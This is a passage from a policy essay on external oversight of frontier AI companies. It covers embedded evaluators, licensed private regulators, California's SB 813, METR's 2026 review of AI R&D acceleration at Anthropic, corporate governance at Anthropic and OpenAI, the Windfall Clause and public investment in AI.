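Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and each needs weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's books take a lot of effort to learn. A regulator could likewise rotate a few approved evaluators among AI companies every two or three years.

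Penalties matter at least as much. If plants cleaned up mainly where they feared punishment, an honest audit of an AI company may change little unless a bad result can delay a model or reduce the company's revenue. A published failure might drive away customers, but that pressure is probably weak for the catastrophic risks that buyers cannot judge.

### Four designs for checking AI companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The table compares them with three other designs, each described as it usually operates or as its supporters propose it.

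| | What the evaluator can see | Who pays | Who appoints it | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government evaluator** | What a law or agreement allows | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government | What the government allows |
| **Hired auditor** | What the contract allows | The company | The company | What the contract allows |
| **Embedded evaluator** | Nearly what an employee sees | A donor, a public fund or the company | So far, the company invites it | Its conclusions, though the company may remove confidential evidence |
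| **Licensed private regulator** | What the licensing rules require | The company | The company, from an approved list | What the licensing rules require |

Government evaluators, who do not need a company's fees, may still need its goodwill. Under the US order of June 2026, companies give early access to their models voluntarily, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order does not let officials block a launch. Officials therefore have some reason to avoid offending companies. A government that wants its own country's developers to win may also prefer not to publicise their failures.

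Hired auditors are quick to arrange but have the weakest incentives to be strict. Embedded evaluators have the best chance of finding problems that no test of a finished model would show. At OpenAI, for example, someone free to talk to several teams might have connected the warnings that came weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may worry about being invited back.

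### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They want to attract private money and talent to the work of inventing better ways to regulate. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
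2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulators compete for clients and devise their own technical requirements for meeting the government's goal.
5. The government checks the outcomes and can suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients fall short.

Suppose the government decides that no AI model on sale may give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. One private regulator might require weeks of testing by biologists, while another might install software that watches for dangerous requests. If both methods worked, companies would choose the cheaper or less disruptive one, so the private regulators would have a reason to keep improving their methods. Officials would not have to specify the method in advance, which helps when the technology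 changes every few months.

The scheme's weak point is that companies choose and pay their regulator, as bond issuers chose and paid rating agencies. It therefore works only if the government notices and punishes leniency. In a later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic and that governments would need the technical expertise to judge results. Officials can judge results fairly easily when they can count them, as with road accidents or access to bank loans. For a catastrophe that has not happened yet, they would have to rely on substitutes such as surprise tests of models that private regulators have already approved.

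*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to examine how the government should pay private regulators. Paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail, because companies behave well under a diligent regulator, which then earns no bounty for its effort. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. A diligent regulator is then paid for keeping its clients safe. The government must still discover the misses, as the surprise rechecks did in Gujarat.

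### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 began as a partial version of this idea. The spring 2025 version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but companies that bought it would have received what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) calls "civil immunity" for harm that a certified model caused. A lenient certifier could therefore have sold companies protection from lawsuits, just as a lenient rating agency could sell banks access to pension funds.

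Legislators first reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove, and later dropped the presumption. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to oversee the private bodies, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The same document names the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor. Legislators then dropped the commission too. The final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)), and became law on 9 September.

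| | Regulatory market | SB 813 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| **What the state sets** | Safety outcomes that private regulators must achieve | Standards for the checkers' competence and independence, by January 2028 |
| **Must companies take part?** | Yes | No |
| **Payment** | Companies pay the private regulator they choose | Companies may pay a market rate, but not one that depends on the result |
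| **Removing a bad checker** | The government can revoke its licence if outcomes are poor | The state can withdraw approval for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements |
| **Effect in court** | Not part of the basic scheme | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

*SB 813* (2026), as posted on CalMatters, also requires the state to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It requires approved checkers to report on their methods and funding every year.

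The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a company can still hire a different checker next time. Dropping the immunity made the law safer but removed companies' main reason to use it. The law now offers something closer to a quality label than to a regulatory market. The label could still become valuable if insurers or large customers insisted on it, or if another law made audits compulsory.

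### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing outside check so far took place in 2026 at Anthropic, where the non-profit METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

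METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. On an index that combines many test scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

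Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also share its main conclusions about risk freely. Readers who trust METR therefore learned a lot, but sceptics have little new evidence to examine. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

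The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

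The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which no outsider could have concluded from the public report alone.

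METR depends on companies for access, which might tempt it to be gentle, but its record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later, METR's staff were working inside the company. Anthropic's tolerance of criticism is encouraging, but it is only one company, and nothing obliged it to invite METR back.

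### Other inspections, and the Accord's auditors

METR has worked inside other companies on more limited terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence on whether agents might deliberately cause harm. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

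In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI within a period that OpenAI defined. METR's home page calls its investigation "brief". An evaluator confined to a set period cannot follow leads beyond it, so it can establish what the evidence it has seen shows but is less able to rule out other problems. An accident investigator with legal powers would decide when the work was finished.

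The White House Accord is due to add hired auditors by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors' job is to "monitor model safety", and the companies have promised controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Stan lists no deadline for publishing the auditors' findings.

On paper, this resembles the old system in Gujarat, except that factories there had to submit their audits to a regulator. Companies in the United States also pay their own financial auditors, but since 2002 a non-profit corporation has decided who may audit listed companies, investigated bad audits and imposed fines. The Accord has no such body. The White House task force could do part of that job fairly cheaply by approving a list of auditors, assigning them to companies and having a second team repeat some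 of the tests.

### Secrecy, security and scarce experts

Anthropic's reason for its redactions deserves some weight. A detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how close a rival is can lead a company to drop precautions. But a company that benefits from secrecy is a poor judge of how much secrecy is necessary. It is also hard to decide what to disclose about the pace of progress, because rivals and the public want the same facts.

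One solution is to have someone else decide on redactions, such as a government official or an arbitrator whom both sides accept. Another is to give the full evidence to a second evaluator, who can say publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions. SB 813 has a modest safeguard for the checkers' own yearly reports. A checker that redacts a report must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. None of these measures would let the public see the evidence, but the company would no longer have sole control over what the public learns from it.

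Security is a weaker objection to embedded evaluators. Each extra person with access gives thieves another target, and an evaluator may need to see the work of many teams. But Anthropic already has more than 5,000 employees, according to the LinkedIn count Andrew Trask used in July, so two or three evaluators who follow the same security rules as employees add little risk.

Expertise is harder to supply. The people best able to judge a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please it even if a public fund pays for the evaluation. Private regulators could offer higher salaries than a government can, but the government would still need experts to check them. METR used the equivalent of two and a half people to study mainly one question at one company. Doing the same at all six of the Accord's signers would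 take about 15 people. Even at $1 million a year each, a levy on the six companies could easily cover the $15 million. It would be much harder to find 15 experts who had not recently worked for one of those companies and would agree not to join one soon afterwards.

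## Would different owners or public money change the incentives?

An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but unless the law requires a particular response, the company's directors decide what to do. Their decision depends partly on who can dismiss them and who receives the profits. An ordinary share gives its owner both a vote and a claim on profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to separate the two, so that people with a public mission can overrule investors.

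Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $1 billion in profit and spare outsiders an expected $5 billion of harm. An investor with a tenth of the shares would lose $100 million and gain almost nothing. A trustee without shares would lose nothing and could weigh the full $5 billion, but would have no financial reason to insist on the delay. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that a company cannot pay such trustees for serving the public well, because the goal is too open-ended.

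### Benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it rarely forces them to.

Members of the public cannot sue a company for striking the balance badly. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, shareholders can sue if they hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Listing therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic, since a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But the courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, so a shareholder who only thought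 Anthropic was reckless would probably lose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors, and its power grew as the company raised money. It can now elect and remove four of seven directors, and it will keep that power after the listing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic chose the original trustees, but sitting trustees have since chosen their successors, who serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

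The four trustees named in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

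*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to rely on the directors they elected or replace them. When one of those directors resigned in May 2026, the trustees left the seat empty until at least early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post. Directors chosen by the Trust then held three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

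Before the listing, a large majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". They expect it to discourage the trustees from making unreasonable demands, but it could also make the trustees too timid.

The listing gave more power to the founders than to the new shareholders. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of general votes, enough to choose the other three directors. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold shares with no general vote. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Impatient investors would therefore struggle to remove the trustees, but the Trust has little power against the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. The founders' special share lapses once their group has had fewer than three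 members for 90 days.

A company with large spending commitments needs rapid growth to pay for them, whoever elects its directors. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its non-profit

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a commercial arm under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, with any excess going to the non-profit. A cap that high does little to slow a race, because an investor who has made five times their money still gains from an earlier launch.

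OpenAI dropped the cap before it had earned enough for the cap to matter. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to abolish it and make the non-profit a shareholder without control. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit under charity law, allowed the cap's removal but insisted that the non-profit keep control, which protected the mission when OpenAI needed investors' money.

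OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires those directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security issues.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints directors** | The Trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the vote for three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
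| **Who can remove them** | The Trust can remove its own choices | The Foundation can, and two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the board in a year |
| **Directors' duty on safety** | Balance it with profit and other interests | Consider only the mission |
| **Who can enforce the mission** | Shareholders, with difficulty | The two attorneys general, and shareholders with difficulty |
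| **Controlling body's claim on profit** | None | 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring |

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the commercial board, but the rest of the Foundation's directors do, so the Foundation is largely supervising itself. The committee also can't act on a danger it hasn't heard about, and in mid-2026 the warnings about OpenAI's agents did not reach even the leaders who restarted the evaluations.

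The Foundation's 26% stake gives it another reason to favour growth. The stake would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). The Foundation's directors decide which causes receive that money, and a costly delay would leave them with less to give.

The attorneys general can intervene if OpenAI breaks the agreement, though Fried and Reiter doubt that these offices have the staff or political strength to do so effectively. Outsiders have had little success. Elon Musk sued to undo the conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late.

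A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, not the size of its stake. The greater danger is that OpenAI will renegotiate its terms. Fried said he would not be surprised if the company asked for looser ones to get a better price (quoted in Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The postponement of the listing to 2027 gives the attorneys general time to announce which conditions they will not reopen.

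### Do boards give in?

OpenAI's board used its full legal power when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff forced it to reverse the decision. All but one of those directors stepped down, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the board endangered investors and achieved the opposite of its aim.

They compare it with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israel and the territories it controls. Boycotts of Unilever followed, and a year later Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there.

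Two failures are too few to condemn this kind of board, and Fried and Reiter accept that OpenAI's directors may have had motives besides safety. But both cases show that a legal veto can fail when someone else controls what the company depends on, which at OpenAI was its staff. A board might do better if it had support from employees and regulators before it confronted management, and if it had smaller powers that it used often, such as delaying one release.

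In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, at great commercial risk. In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, published on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt notes that OpenAI did not visibly resist the government's demands, though its mission controls were more elaborate. He credits the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. This is only one dispute, but it suggests that corporate form matters less than who holds the powers. Anthropic's structure also allowed it to give way to competition that same month, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short.

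Even an ideal board governs only one company, and Fried and Reiter expect companies without such boards to take whatever opportunities that company gives up.

### The Windfall Clause

A company could also change who benefits from winning. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits they later earn. The promise has a low expected cost today because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits, and it would be much harder to obtain from a company that already had them.

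The rates rise with profit as a share of world output, much like income tax brackets. The table uses illustrative rates and assumes that world output is $120 trillion a year and the company's profit is $3 trillion a year.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% | $120 billion | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
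| From 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.8 trillion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |

The company would give away $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profit. Alphabet, which earned roughly $130 billion in 2025, would owe only about $100 million.

Sharing profits in this way does little to slow a race. If both companies in the two-company game gave away half of every payoff, then against a careful rival A would get 4 from rushing and 3 from taking care, so it would still rush. Higher rates on larger profits don't change this as long as the company keeps some of each extra dollar.

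The result can change if a company also cares about harm, because the clause reduces its profit but not the harm. Suppose A's 8 from rushing is 10 in profit minus 2 for the risk of disaster, and its 6 from care is 7 in profit minus 1 for that risk. If A gives away 70% of its profit, rushing is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and care is worth 2.1 − 1 = 1.1. Care becomes the better choice only if the clause takes more than two-thirds of the profit, far above the 12% in the example.

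Sharing payoffs with the rival works better. If each company gave the other a fraction s of its payoff, a company that rushed against a careful rival would get 8(1 − s) + 2s = 8 − 6s. That is less than the 6 from mutual care once s is above one third, and care is then also better against a rival that rushes. Competition law would probably forbid such a deal, but partial ownership already links some rivals. Zinner puts Google's stake in Anthropic at 13.4%. In the game, a company that received all of its own payoff plus 13.4% of its rival's would still rush against a careful rival, because it would get about 8.3 from rushing and 6.8 from care.

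The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is more favourable to the idea, because sharing the windfall could reduce enmity between teams and so lower the risk of disaster. A Windfall Clause would have that effect only if the losers expected the winner to keep its promise and minded losing the money more than losing control. The second assumption is doubtful for executives who say they fear what a less careful rival would do with powerful AI.

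Charitable shareholdings are the nearest existing equivalent. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth roughly $70 billion at the $83 offer price. These holdings spread the gains, but they also give the charities that benefit a reason to want the company to succeed.

### Public computing, purchases and taxes

Governments can pay for work that companies neglect. University researchers and small companies can apply to use the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 and has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. It cost £225 million (about $300 million). Anthropic's commitments for a single year are more than 200 times that amount.

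Isambard-AI is large enough to let academics study existing models and check companies' safety claims, but it does not reduce what a company gains by rushing. Neither does Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions trained on a public supercomputer and released in 2025. A public model gives users an alternative built without a profit motive, but it will put little pressure on frontier developers unless it is nearly as capable as their models.

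Purchasing conditions directly change what companies are rewarded for. In the mid-1980s, when hardly any carmaker offered driver's airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars equipped with them, and Ford soon offered the airbags to the public. The order gave Ford a guaranteed buyer, though a new federal safety rule was also pushing carmakers toward airbags. A government could similarly buy AI only from companies that allow embedded evaluators.

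A government's orders would have to be large to change developers' incentives. In 2025 the Defense Department offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so even the full $200 million equals little more than one day's revenue. The department's dispute with Anthropic also shows that a government may use its buying power to demand fewer precautions.

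Subsidies for safety research make precautions cheaper, so a large enough subsidy could change a company's decision about whether to take them, just as a fine could. But the government would have to tell real precautions from relabelled product research, and the company could spend the money it saved on making models more capable. Grants to independent researchers avoid that problem, but they don't change the company's own decision.

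A tax on profits has the same weakness as the Windfall Clause. A tax on the computing power used to train more capable models would work better, because it would make rapid development more expensive. Current US policy instead makes rapid expansion cheaper, because a 2025 tax law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment and domestic research.

### Should governments shape the market?

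The economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks governments should do more than correct markets after they fail. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she traces the internet, GPS and other technologies in the iPhone to public funding, and argues that taxpayers carried much of the risk while private companies kept most of the reward. In 2009 and 2010, for example, the US government backed the solar company Solyndra with $535 million and the carmaker Tesla with $465 million. Solyndra went bankrupt. Tesla repaid its loan, but taxpayers got no share of its later growth.

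In a 2023 paper, Mazzucato and the economist Dani Rodrik examine how governments can attach conditions to support, such as sharing profits or meeting public goals. AI companies want electricity, land and access to public data, which governments could offer only to developers that accept outside audits or limits on how fast they develop AI. A citizens' assembly could help set the public goals.

Critics doubt that officials can choose a good direction. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi argue that Mazzucato gives the state too much credit for private invention. Her examples are also limited as evidence for AI safety, because they show that public money can help build an industry quickly, not that it can persuade a rich industry to slow down. Conditions on public support will work only if companies need that support more than they value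 the freedom to race.

Taking shares in return for support can also make a government less willing to regulate a company. In 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits but no control, and the government would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a launch.

### Would a public developer be safer?

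Public ownership removes shareholders but not rivals or deadlines. NASA is a public agency, yet its managers pressed for Challenger's launch. The US government started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared a German bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its own project, he left, but almost all his colleagues stayed. A state that wanted to beat China could rush an AI project in the same way, and secrecy would make its mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

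State ownership also gives a powerful technology to people who already control the police and the army. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department in February because it was a separate company with its own income. The director of a government laboratory who refused the same order would probably lose the job. Private ownership also concentrates power, since seven founders hold most of Anthropic's general votes, but they don't have a government's power to arrest critics.

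Dividing control would reduce this danger. A public laboratory could have an independent board, fixed terms for its directors and a safety office that reports to the legislature. Several countries could also share control of it, as more than 20 do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. Sharing control would make it harder for any one government to misuse the work and would let members see directly how fast it was advancing. But CERN's members could agree to publish their results partly because particle physics offered little military or commercial advantage, whereas frontier AI offers both.
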